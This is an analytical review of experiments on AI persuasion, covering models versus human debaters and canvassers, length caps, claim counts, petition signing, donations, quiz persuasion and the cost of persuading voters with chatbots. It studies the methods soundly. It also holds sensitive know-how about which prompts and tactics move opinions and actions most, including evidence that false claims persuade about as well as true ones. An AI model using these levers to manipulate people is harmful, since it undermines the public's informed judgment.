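The paper's first three experiments measured opinions, and a fourth measured donations to charity. Participants came from Prolific, an online panel, and rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. One position was that the UK should ban social media for under-16s. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a text conversation with a model or a human persuader, or to an active control in which ChatGPT-4o chatted about a non-political topic. They did not tell participants whether their partner was human. After the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes, participants rated the position again.

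The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All received the information prompt that worked best in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, so the human persuaders competed against models instructed to supply facts.

| Persuaders | Number | Pay | Persuasive effect, in points | Models' lead, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
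| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 an hour, about £8 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation, same prizes | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | £30 an hour, about £10 per conversation, same prizes | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, same prizes | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

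The researchers found the selected laypeople by holding a four-round tournament in which 1,154 panel members tried to persuade others, and inviting roughly the best tenth. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising company and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Bonuses depended on how persuasive people were, which makes it less likely that the human scores were low for lack of effort.

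The models moved opinions by about 13 points, more than any group of human persuaders. They also did better on each of the ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader, counting the coached debaters twice, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded the models' average. The method pulls extreme individual results towards the group average, which could hide an exceptionally persuasive person. Without that adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the models' average, but chance alone would produce about 16.

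Debaters received eight hours of coaching between the first and second experiments. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its prompt, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted opinion, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, their messages were 19 per cent longer and they made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5.

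### What the cap removed

In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the models produced 294 words in less than a second. The experiment's rules caused some of this gap, because the platform disabled copying and pasting and didn't let human persuaders type while they waited for an answer. These restrictions kept AI-generated text out of the human conversations, but the researchers acknowledge that they may have slowed people down compared with settings where people can paste in prepared answers.

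For the second experiment, the researchers added a condition in which models had to write at about the debaters' length and speed, with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per message. The delay was easy to impose. Length was harder, since models followed instructions about word counts only loosely, so the researchers gave each model a new target every day:

*ℓ* = (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*)

where *E* is the average length they wanted, *M* the model's average so far, and *p* the share of the planned sample already collected. Suppose a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40 per cent of the sample. To finish at 51, it needs to average (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words from then on. This procedure matches the average length over the whole experiment but leaves individual messages free to run long or short.

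Under the cap, the models' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (interval −1.7 to 1.6). In a direct comparison, models without the cap led those with it by 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5). Conversations with the capped models lasted 6.4 turns on average, against 6.5 without the cap and 4.7 for the coached debaters, so the cap didn't reduce the lead by making people leave early.

With the cap, the models lost their lead over the coached debaters but kept most of their persuasive effect. Their effect was about 13.8 points without the cap and 9.7 with it, the same as the coached debaters' effect. The cap therefore removed about 30 per cent of the models' effect, although it cut the length of their messages by more than four-fifths. The bans on facts in Canada and Poland removed 59 and 78 per cent. These experiments differ in too many ways for a precise comparison, but it seems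 that a model can keep most of its influence while writing much less, provided that it can use some facts.

### Changes that came with the cap

The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the models lost their lead because they gave less information, and cite participants' ratings as support. Ratings of the strength of the partner's arguments and of how much participants had learned each fell by about 11.8 points. Ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by 6.8 and 6.4 points, while ratings of how human the partner seemed rose by 7.5.

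This pattern fits a loss of information, but the score for feeling understood fell by more than 6 points, which isn't trivial. The ratings of argument strength may also partly reflect length itself.

The cap also made participants wait 92 seconds for each message, or almost ten minutes over 6.4 turns. Some of them presumably lost the thread or opened another window. If so, boredom caused part of the 4.2-point loss, and a model with short but instant replies would have kept some of its lead. But the slow replies may also have made the model seem more human and thoughtful, which could have made it more persuasive.

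An experiment could separate these influences by assigning reply length (long or short) and speed (fast or slow) independently. The closest evidence on short, fast replies comes from the conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, where telling the model to be concise halved the length of its replies without detectably reducing their effect. The model reduced its attempts to build rapport by 1.12 standard deviations, but its use of facts and evidence by only 0.35. A model with 51 words per message can cut much less before it has to drop evidence.

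The two results are just about compatible. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, a loss of 4.2 points when claims fall from 37 to 12 implies a loss of about 1.5 points when they fall from 26.2 to 17.7, as they did in the concise condition. That is right at the edge of the interval from the conspiracy experiment. So persuasion may fall only a little with moderate trimming and a fair amount with severe trimming.

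### How well the number of claims predicts persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to extract every checkable claim from the persuaders' messages and look it up on the web. They plotted the average persuasive effect in each of 13 conditions, human and AI, against the average number of claims per conversation on a logarithmic scale. A straight line through the 13 points accounted for 89 per cent of the variation between conditions (*R*² = 0.89). When they counted only accurate claims, *R*² fell to 0.75.

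The *R*² of 0.89 comes from 13 points, each an average over many conversations, and averaging hides most of the variation. The number of claims could predict the average for a condition almost perfectly and still be a poor predictor of which individual conversations were persuasive. The conditions also differ in much more than the number of claims. Elite debaters know more than random panel members, write better and have more practice, and any quality that increases from laypeople to debaters to language models would produce a similar line. Only the comparison between models with and without the cap changes the number of claims while keeping the persuader the same, and it also changes length and speed.

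The estimates are also uncertain because there are so few points. If we treat the conditions as independent, the approximate 95 per cent intervals are 0.67 to 0.97 for all claims and 0.36 to 0.92 for accurate claims.

The researchers also used a regression on individual conversations to predict the final opinion from the logarithm of the number of claims and whether the persuader was human. When they excluded the capped models, human persuaders were 0.9 points less effective than models that made the same number of claims, and the interval (−3.0 to 1.1) included zero. The researchers consider this consistent with information accounting for much of the models' advantage. The regression is weaker evidence than the cap experiment because the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims in each conversation.

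When the researchers included the capped models in the regression, the sign changed, and human persuaders were 1.4 points more effective at the same number of claims (−0.1 to 3.0). A rough reconstruction from the published averages suggests why:

| Persuader | Words per conversation | Claims per conversation | Persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models without the cap | 1,900 | 37 | 13.8 |
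| Models with the cap | 330 | 12 | 9.7 |
| Coached debaters | 290 | 4.6 | 9.7 |

(The word counts multiply average message length by average number of turns. The debaters' 4.6 claims follow from the report that coaching added 1.6 claims, or 54 per cent.)

The capped models and the coached debaters were equally persuasive and used about the same number of words, but the models made more than twice as many claims. If only the number of claims mattered, we could predict the capped models' lead over the debaters from the two rows for the models. The logarithmic rule predicts a lead of about 3.6 points, well outside the interval of −1.7 to 1.6. The same calculation with words instead of claims predicts a lead of about 0.3 points, well inside the interval.

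The comparison counts against using the number of claims as a measure of persuasiveness for both people and models. It doesn't show that persuasion comes from words rather than claims. Debaters train for years to choose the point that matters and explain why, so 4.6 well-chosen claims might well persuade as much as 12 ordinary ones.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, training a second model to select the most persuasive reply at each turn made two open models 2.32 points more persuasive, but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At the study's rate of 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims account for about 0.35 points of the gain. The selected replies must have been better in some way that a count of claims doesn't measure.

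Claim counts also vary a lot between studies. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused a persuasion prompt and 60 positions from that study with a newer model, and found 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the original. The newer model is the most obvious reason, but the comparison wasn't controlled. A fixed number of claims therefore can't serve as a standard of persuasiveness across studies, at least until researchers agree on how to count them. Outsiders can't recount the claims in the contest with human persuaders either, because the researchers can't share most transcripts under a policy of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that supported the work.

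### True claims and false ones

The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion somewhat worse than the total number of claims did, although the intervals overlap so much that the difference may be chance. If people were weighing evidence and spotting errors, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. The total number of claims also tracked persuasion closely even though accuracy varied widely between models. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

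The earlier British experiments support the same conclusion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found no sign that inaccurate claims were especially persuasive after adjusting for the total number of claims. It also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. Compared with the average condition, the persuasive effect would rise from 9.4 to 15.9 points and the number of claims from 5.6 to 22.1. The share of inaccurate claims would rise from 16.0 to 29.7 per cent, so a typical conversation would contain six or seven false claims instead of about one.

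In these tests, a model seems to score about as well for a plausible made-up claim as for a true one. This doesn't establish that accuracy is irrelevant, because models rarely made claims absurd enough for participants to notice, and participants had little opportunity to check. If people could look things up during the conversation, false claims might backfire.

### Why more claims might persuade more

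Hackenburg and colleagues leave open three explanations for the link between claims and persuasion. Each claim may add a little to the case. More claims may make it more likely that one fits what the person cares about. Or people may take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims themselves.

The idea of a fitting claim is easy to put into numbers. If each claim has a probability *q* of addressing the person's real concern, the probability that at least one of *n* claims does so is

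1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* = 0.1, the chance that at least one claim fits is 72 per cent for 12 claims and 98 per cent for 37, so tripling the number of claims brings a modest gain, much as lifting the cap did. A debater who makes 4.6 claims would reach the same 72 per cent if each had about a 24 per cent chance of fitting. This would explain why debaters and capped models tied. It would also explain why brevity reduced the effect so little in the conspiracy experiment, where the model knew each participant's reasons from the start. Costello and colleagues suggest that the right counterevidence may matter more than the volume of facts.

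If each claim adds a little, the tie is harder to explain, unless each of the debaters' claims was much stronger. The gain from extra claims also seems to diminish. The 25 extra claims that models made without the cap were associated with a gain of 4.2 points, or about 0.17 points each, roughly half the rate in the earlier study. Later claims may be weaker because models lead with their best ones.

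The cue explanation, which comes from Petty and Cacioppo's work on the number of arguments, predicts that accuracy should matter little, as seems to be the case. It also predicts that the number of arguments should matter most to people with less ability or motivation to judge their content. The models' lead over human persuaders was larger among participants who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, against 5.4 among those who knew more). But people who know less about an issue also have more to learn from a list of facts, so this result doesn't show whether the facts worked as a cue or as real information.

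Researchers could test the explanations against each other by having a model write a long reply and editing it before anyone reads it. One group would see the five claims that best fit the reader's stated concern, another would see five claims picked at random, and a third would see every claim. If the five best-fitting claims persuaded readers as much as the full list did, fit would be the likely explanation. A fourth group could see a list of irrelevant facts as long as the full list, to check whether the number of claims is persuasive by itself.

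### Whether volume belongs in the score

One argument for counting volume is that it is part of a model's ability to persuade. A barrister who has read the whole file is a better advocate than one who has read only the summary, and nobody would correct for that difference when choosing which to hire. Language models may be persuasive precisely because they know a lot and can produce it at once. On this view, a cap under-represents the construct, in Messick's sense, because it stops the model from using one of its main abilities. The cap is also artificial, since a commercial chatbot doesn't wait 92 seconds before sending 51 words. Anyone who wants to know how far a released model could shift opinion needs the score without the cap.

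The opposing case is that much or all of the variance due to volume is construct-irrelevant. A developer could raise a model's score by telling it to list more facts, without improving its arguments. False claims would raise the score too. Length seems to help even when the listener is a machine. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), language models tried to persuade other models, and raising the limit on length generally made the messages more persuasive, though not at every step. Discriminant validity is also a problem. If the number of claims predicts the results of a large experiment with an *R*² of 0.89, the experiment may be ranking models largely by how much they write when asked for information.

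Whether volume belongs in the score depends on the construct. It belongs if the construct is persuasion by whatever works, as do false claims and the impression of strength that a long list creates, but if the construct is persuasion with arguments and facts, volume belongs only to the extent that the extra claims are true and relevant to the reader. Nobody has yet measured how much of the 4.2 points comes from such claims. The weak role of accuracy and the debaters' success with so few claims are reasons to suspect that a good part of it doesn't.

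Developers could handle this by testing each model with and without a cap on length. Suppose model A moves opinions by 14 points without the cap and 9 with it, while model B moves them by 12 and 11. Model A could shift opinion more if someone deployed it as it is, but model B persuades more per word and would probably be more persuasive in text messages or on social media, where people don't read 300 words at a time. The cap in this test should apply only to length, because adding a delay makes the test slower and the result harder to interpret.

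## Petitions, donations and quiz answers as outcomes

Most of the experiments so far scored persuaders by how far people moved an opinion slider. Anyone worried about AI persuasion mostly cares about what people do afterwards, so it matters whether the models and prompts that change stated opinions most also change behaviour most.

### Getting people to sign

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured both opinions and actions after the same conversations. They ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. A model spent about seven minutes trying to persuade each treated participant to sign a real petition, such as one about the risk of nuclear war or the treatment of mother pigs. The control group talked to a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

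Afterwards, all participants could sign the petition by entering their name and email address, agreeing to receive updates from the organisation behind it, and clicking a button. The researchers counted as signers only those who completed every step. Participants also rated their support for the petition on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation.

The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The second experiment used some newer models, different prompts and two new issues, so we can't tell which of these changes caused the larger increase.

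Other actions changed less. In the first experiment, people who had talked to a persuasive model gave the organisation 8p more of their study bonus than the control group did. They could also raise up to £3 for it by clicking the screen up to 100 times, and they made only 2.3 more clicks than the control group. The difference in clicks was no longer significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

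People can sign a petition without having changed their minds. The control group learned about the petition from the survey, but their conversation partner never asked them to sign it. A second control group, in which the model briefly described the petition and asked for a signature, would show how much of the effect comes from the request alone.

### Strong on attitudes, weak on signing

If attitude tests predict behaviour, the conditions that raise support most should also raise signing most. The first experiment had 15 conditions, combining five models with three kinds of prompt, and the correlation between the effects on support and on signing was .05. The second compared eight persuasion strategies and found a correlation of .18. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

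The gap is clearest for the prompt to give information about the issue. Prompts of this kind fill a conversation with factual claims, and they did best in earlier experiments on attitudes. In the first petition experiment, this prompt raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen persuasion prompts. But it raised signing by about 12 points, compared with 13 for the random prompts.

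In the second experiment, providing information about the issue was again among the strongest strategies for changing attitudes, but it had the smallest effect of the eight on signing, at 16.2 points. The most effective prompt for signing, at 23.7 points, described all the other strategies and let the model choose. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act had the second-largest effect (21.2 points), followed by leading them through a series of growing commitments (20.6).

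Participants also rated how much they had learned. Across conditions, these ratings correlated .87 with effects on support in the first experiment and .85 in the second, but −.15 and −.16 with effects on signing.

### How noise can hide a correlation

A correlation near zero can arise even when attitudes predict behaviour perfectly. Suppose five prompts have these effects, in points, and the researchers see only the effects on attitude and the measured effects on signing:

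| Prompt | Effect on attitude | True effect on signing | Sampling error | Measured effect on signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 11 | +3 | 14 |
| B | 4 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| C | 6 | 13 | −1 | 12 |
| D | 8 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| E | 10 | 15 | −2 | 13 |

The true effects on signing correlate perfectly with the effects on attitude, but the measured effects have a correlation of exactly 0. Errors of this size are common even with several hundred people per condition. The first petition experiment had about 430 in each, so the standard error of the share who signed was about 2 points.

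Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, analyse the same problem at Netflix, where researchers want to know whether changes that improve a quick measure also improve a slow one. For conditions that share a control group, their result implies that, on average,

observed covariance = true covariance + *w*/*n*

where *n* is the number of people per condition and *w* is the covariance between the two outcomes among people in the same condition. The same rule applies to the variance of each outcome. Noise therefore spreads out the measured effects, which weakens the correlation unless the noise in the two outcomes is itself correlated. Adding conditions doesn't remove this bias, but adding people to each condition reduces it.

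In the second petition experiment, the noise seems to have been moderate. A test of whether the eight strategies differed in their effects on signing gave a chi-squared value of 22.4, compared with about 7 expected by chance. This implies that roughly 69 per cent of the variation between the measured effects was real. If the researchers measured the attitude effects almost perfectly, a true correlation of .70 would appear as about .58. In the first experiment, which had fewer than half as many people per condition, it would appear as about .50 if the true effects varied as much.

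The small number of conditions is a bigger problem. Approximate 95 per cent intervals for the correlation run from −.47 to .55 in the first experiment and from −.60 to .79 in the second. Combining the experiments gives an interval from −.37 to .51, and allowing for noise raises the upper limit to about .7. A nearly perfect correlation is therefore unlikely, but the experiments could easily have missed a fairly strong one.

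All the conditions also used capable models, and the eight strategies' effects on signing ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 points. If the researchers had included models too weak to stay on topic, which would presumably change neither opinions nor behaviour, they would probably have found a higher correlation between the two.

The null result is more credible because Hackenburg and colleagues explored the correlation in the first experiment and then planned the same analysis in advance for the second. The attitude effects also correlated .87 with ratings of learning, which would be unlikely if they were mostly noise. This suggests that noise in the attitude effects doesn't explain the null result.

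The results for the information prompt are better evidence than either correlation because they compare larger groups. In the first experiment, about 2,100 people got this prompt and about as many got a random one. A rough interval for the difference in signing runs from 4 percentage points lower with the information prompt to 2 points higher, so the extra attitude change brought at most a small gain in signatures. In the second, the signing rate with the information prompt was about 4 points below the average for the other seven prompts, a gap of roughly three standard errors. It therefore seems fairly safe to say that facts about an issue can raise an attitude score without raising the number of people who sign.

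Another way to judge a stand-in measure is to ask what someone would gain by acting on it. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) applies this test to past experiments at a company. In the petition study, a campaigner who chose the information prompt for its effect on attitudes would have raised signing by 16.2 points, less than the average of about 19.7 points from choosing a strategy at random.

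### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that changing minds and prompting action are different processes that work on different people. Effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who did not already support the petition, and effects on signing among those who did.

Someone who moves from 2 to 4 on the seven-point scale raises the attitude score but probably still won't sign, while someone who starts at 7 can sign without changing the score. Facts about nuclear weapons might help persuade the first person, but the second may only need a prompt to sign now.

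The scale could create part of this pattern, because the researchers defined supporters as people who started above 5, which left them at most about a point to move. Hackenburg and colleagues report a check which indicates that this ceiling doesn't explain the result, but the comparison of supporters with others was exploratory. The result also fits what campaigners have long assumed about persuasion and turnout, so it is plausible, but it still needs a planned test.

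Behaviour is not automatically a more valid outcome than attitude, because validity depends on how persuasion is defined. Getting a supporter to sign a petition counts as persuasion if the construct is influence by any means, and an attitude test would miss it. If persuasion requires a change of mind, it doesn't count, and a test that counts signatures measures something else.

The distinction may also explain why O'Keefe found that the relative effectiveness of messages was similar whether measured by attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Several of the petition prompts targeted the act of signing directly, so we expect them to affect behaviour more than opinions.

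### Donations to Save the Children

Hackenburg and colleagues used donations as the outcome in the fourth experiment of their contest between models and human persuaders. With the petition study in mind, they prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve, instead of facts about the problem in general.

The study compared the model with 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, people who talked to the model gave 21.3 percentage points more of the bonus (95 per cent interval 16.6 to 26.0), and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 points more (1.5 to 11.6). The difference between the model and the canvassers was 14.7 points (11.3 to 18.1), or about 15p per person.

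The researchers describe the model as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is much less certain than the model's 14.7-point lead because the canvassers' effect could be as small as 1.5 points. The control group had only 341 people, but its size doesn't affect the direct comparison between the model and the canvassers.

Participants also rated their partner on 14 items covering seven ways of encouraging donations, and the model scored higher on every one. Its largest lead was on helping people plan their donation, although its prompt told it to focus on the impact of donations. A general impression may have influenced all the answers, as with the schoolchildren who gave classmates they liked high ratings on everything. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. The ratings are therefore poor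 evidence about which technique worked.

This experiment shows that a model's advantage over professionals can extend from changing opinions to raising money, at least when the money is a small bonus people have just received. About 4.5 months later, participants got another £1 and the same choice. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second donation.

The result is compatible with the petition study. Models beat canvassers on both opinions and donations, but that comparison involves only two kinds of persuader, whose performance may differ for many reasons. The donation experiment used one model, one prompt and one charity, so it can't show whether the prompts that change opinions most also raise the most money. It also didn't test information about the issue, the strategy that did badly at getting people to sign. It suggests that information can prompt action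 when it concerns what the action will achieve, but a direct test would have to assign both kinds of information at random.

### Quiz answers with money at stake

A quiz with correct answers lets researchers pay people for accuracy, so anyone who gives a wrong answer just to please the persuader earns less. It also shows whether persuasion leaves people better or worse informed. Liu, Salvi and colleagues used this design in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2026), a revision of a 2025 paper whose first author was Philipp Schoenegger.

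Quiz takers answered ten questions with two options each, either alone or while chatting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader. For each question, the persuader was told to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer.

| Quiz takers | Correct when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
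|---|---|---|
| With Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| With a human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent right. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for a falsehood. Accuracy could rise by only about 30 points but could fall by 70, so the larger drop doesn't mean that falsehoods were more persuasive. Claude closed 41 per cent of the gap to a perfect score when it argued for the truth, and removed 22 per cent of the correct answers when it argued for a falsehood.

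Overall, people chose the assigned answer 67.5 per cent of the time with Claude and 59.9 per cent with a human. These compliance rates aren't persuasive effects because they include answers that people would have chosen anyway. (For truthful persuasion, the paper's compliance rates are also 6 or 7 points higher than its accuracy rates. With two options, the figures should match unless the researchers scored some questions differently.)

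Claude's lead over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about 1 point with each further question, which implies a lead of about 4 points on the tenth. A one-question quiz would therefore have shown a much larger advantage than the ten-question average of 7.6 points.

The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer, where compliance fell by 1.6 points per question. The fall of 0.5 points when it argued for the right answer could be due to chance. After people had firmly resisted one of Claude's false arguments, their compliance dropped from 72.6 to 60.5 per cent. Resisting a human persuader's false argument made no significant difference. These analyses were exploratory, but they suggest that people noticed some of Claude's errors and trusted it less afterwards.

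Claude's confident style may have helped it at first. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words such as "completely" and "absolutely" than people did, and heavier use was associated with higher compliance. But confident wording can't explain in general why models beat people, because the models in the contest over British policy used fewer of these words than the human persuaders.

### Assistants that are always wrong

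Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to ignore a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. On the first four, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched.

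Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. Both experiments used a fifth question that the participant felt unsure about. The third experiment assigned feedback at random and used a question that the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 per cent.

| Adviser's record | Unsure, with feedback | Unsure, no feedback | Confident and correct, with feedback | Confident and correct, no feedback |
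|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

People relied much less on an adviser that had always been wrong if they received feedback, but without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference. The always-wrong adviser did slightly better in the third experiment, but a gap of 10 points is well within chance with only about 50 people per group. The first three experiments also used psychology students at one university, so other groups might be quicker to spot errors.

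In the second experiment, when participants received no feedback, they reported that the always-wrong model made more mistakes than the always-right one, but they followed both models' advice equally often. Asking people how much they trusted the model would not have revealed this.

The third experiment also tested a bare hint, a message stating only that the LLM assistant recommended a particular answer. Hints changed 17 per cent of participants' confident, correct answers, while conversations changed 42 per cent. The researchers calculated from participants' stated confidence that about 3 per cent would have changed by chance, so more than a third of the effect of a conversation may come from the model just taking a position. The rest required a conversation, but it could reflect the model's manner as well as its arguments.

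A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave everyone feedback. On the final question, GPT-5 persuaded 90 per cent of people if it had always been right before and 55 per cent if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51 and 45 per cent, so GPT-5's lead was 39 points in the first case and 10 in the second. A quiz score for persuasiveness therefore means little unless researchers also report how accurate the persuader had been beforehand.

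## From paid participants to real audiences

The people who signed petitions or gave away part of a bonus in these experiments had agreed to take part in a study, and researchers paid them to finish it. Most people a campaign wants to persuade haven't agreed to listen, and they may never see the message. Or they may half-hear it while cooking, hear the opposite view an hour later, and forget both before they vote.

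### The survey effect as one factor in a product

We can write these losses as a product:

*R* = *E* × *p* × *a* × *c* × *d*

where *R* is the change in support across everyone the campaign wants to reach and *E* is the persuasive effect in a survey. The share of people who meet the persuader is *p*. The other three factors are the fractions of the effect that remain when people pay only ordinary attention (*a*), after they hear competing messages (*c*), and when the time comes to decide (*d*).

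Suppose a city holds a referendum on closing its centre to cars, and supporters of the ban can choose between a chatbot and a video advertisement. With invented numbers:

| Factor | Chatbot | Advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on paid participants, in percentage points | 12 | 8 |
| Share of residents who meet the persuader | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Fraction left with ordinary attention | 0.70 | 0.15 |
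| Fraction left after competing messages | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fraction left on polling day | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Effect across all residents, in percentage points | 0.034 | 0.144 |
| Extra supporters per 100,000 residents | 34 | 144 |

The chatbot is one and a half times as persuasive in the survey but wins about a quarter as many supporters. A more persuasive model that moved paid participants by 18 points would win 50 supporters, while getting 10 per cent of residents to talk to the existing chatbot would win 168.

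Each factor has to apply to the people who got through the earlier steps. If only residents who already favour the ban agree to chat, the chatbot can't convert many of them, so its average effect in a survey is the wrong number for the first row.

### What a persuaded voter costs

In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller split persuasion into two steps: a person must first receive a message and may then accept it. Chen and colleagues point out that most tests of language models measure only acceptance, because the researcher guarantees that participants receive the message. They tried to estimate both steps and how much the resulting persuasion would cost.

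They used two survey experiments to measure acceptance. In the first, the chatbot and the teacher's video were still tied when participants answered again five weeks later. The second experiment, with 5,267 people, replaced the three-minute video with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The chatbot, now based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raised the share of people in favour by almost the same amount as the advertisements did. The advertisements did slightly better on the five-point scale, by 0.059 points.

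To estimate what an advertisement achieves outside a survey, Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the survey effect would remain if people saw it as a YouTube advertisement they couldn't skip. The median answer was 14 per cent, but the answers ranged from 1 to 60, and the researchers used the lowest. The video had raised support for in-state tuition by about 5 percentage points in the later survey, so they assumed a real effect of 0.05 points, or one voter persuaded for every 2,000 showings. Practitioners told them that 1,000 showings cost about $50 in the 2024 election season, which gives about $100 per persuaded voter.

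Persuading voters with a chatbot requires recruiting people who are willing to talk to it. Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat, and 55 people wrote at least one message. Including computing, each conversation cost $3.68. Offering people $1 to take part lowered this to $2.64, and recruiting them through Prolific would cost $2.39 per conversation. If each conversation has the full lasting effect of 5 percentage points, the cost per persuaded voter is $74 with advertisements alone, $53 with the $1 offer and $48 through Prolific.

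These figures make chatbots look cheaper than advertisements, but the comparison discounts the advertisement's effect by 99 per cent and the chatbot's by nothing. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Survey effect that remains for advertisements | Survey effect that remains for chatbots | Cost per voter, advertisements | Cost per voter, chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | $100 | $48–74 |
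| 14% | 100% | $7 | $48–74 |
| 14% | 14% | $7 | $340–530 |
| 1% | 1% | $100 | $4,800–7,400 |

Only the first row, which Chen and colleagues used, favours chatbots. They also chose the higher of two advertising prices. In Google's data, 1,000 showings cost $2.70 to $8.10. At those prices, the first row's $100 would fall to between $5 and $16.

Persuasion effects measured in paid participants may need a smaller discount for chatbots than for advertisements, since someone who types a reply has at least read the question. But applying no discount is too generous. Chen and colleagues assumed that anyone who wrote a single message was persuaded as much as a paid participant, even though they noticed that people who came through Meta engaged less than people on Prolific. They call the calculation a bounding exercise, and it works better as an estimate of how cheap chatbot persuasion could be if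 everything went well than as a comparison of the two methods. It also counts each change of opinion about a policy as a vote, although someone can change their mind about tuition fees and still vote for the same party.

Scale is a separate problem. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 voters. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement that offered payment, 73 wrote two or more messages, fewer than one in a hundred. At that rate, a campaign that showed the advertisement to 130 million American adults would gain about 57,000 voters, again assuming the full effect.

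Newer models are more persuasive once people are talking to them. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran a similar experiment in August 2025 with models from four developers. On immigration, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and a campaign advertisement raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised support by 13.6 points and the advertisement by an estimated 5.9. A technical fault had replaced the minimum wage advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers took its effect from the 2025 study and adjusted it for differences between the samples.

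This later study measured opinions only immediately after the conversation and didn't estimate the cost of exposure. If the lasting effect of chatbots grew from 5 points to about 7.5, in proportion to their new advantage over advertisements, the earlier costs of $48 to $74 would fall to between $32 and $49. That would be a real improvement, but a small one compared with the differences between the rows of the table.

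### Exposure varies more than persuasiveness

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay from December 2025, generalizes this observation. A message's total influence depends on how much it persuades each person and how many people see it. Popular digital content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. An average message with a huge audience therefore usually has more influence than a very persuasive one with a typical audience.

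Data from the experiment with 24 models fit the second half of this claim. In that experiment, a message two standard deviations above the average, more persuasive than about 39 in 40 others, would move opinions by 12.6 points, just over twice the average of 5.8.

The argument is weaker when the typical effect is close to zero. If most election leaflets change support by 0.01 points and an unusually good one changes it by 0.3, the good one has the same total effect as a typical leaflet sent to 30 times as many people. The argument also doesn't apply to someone who needs to persuade only a few particular people, such as the members of a planning committee.

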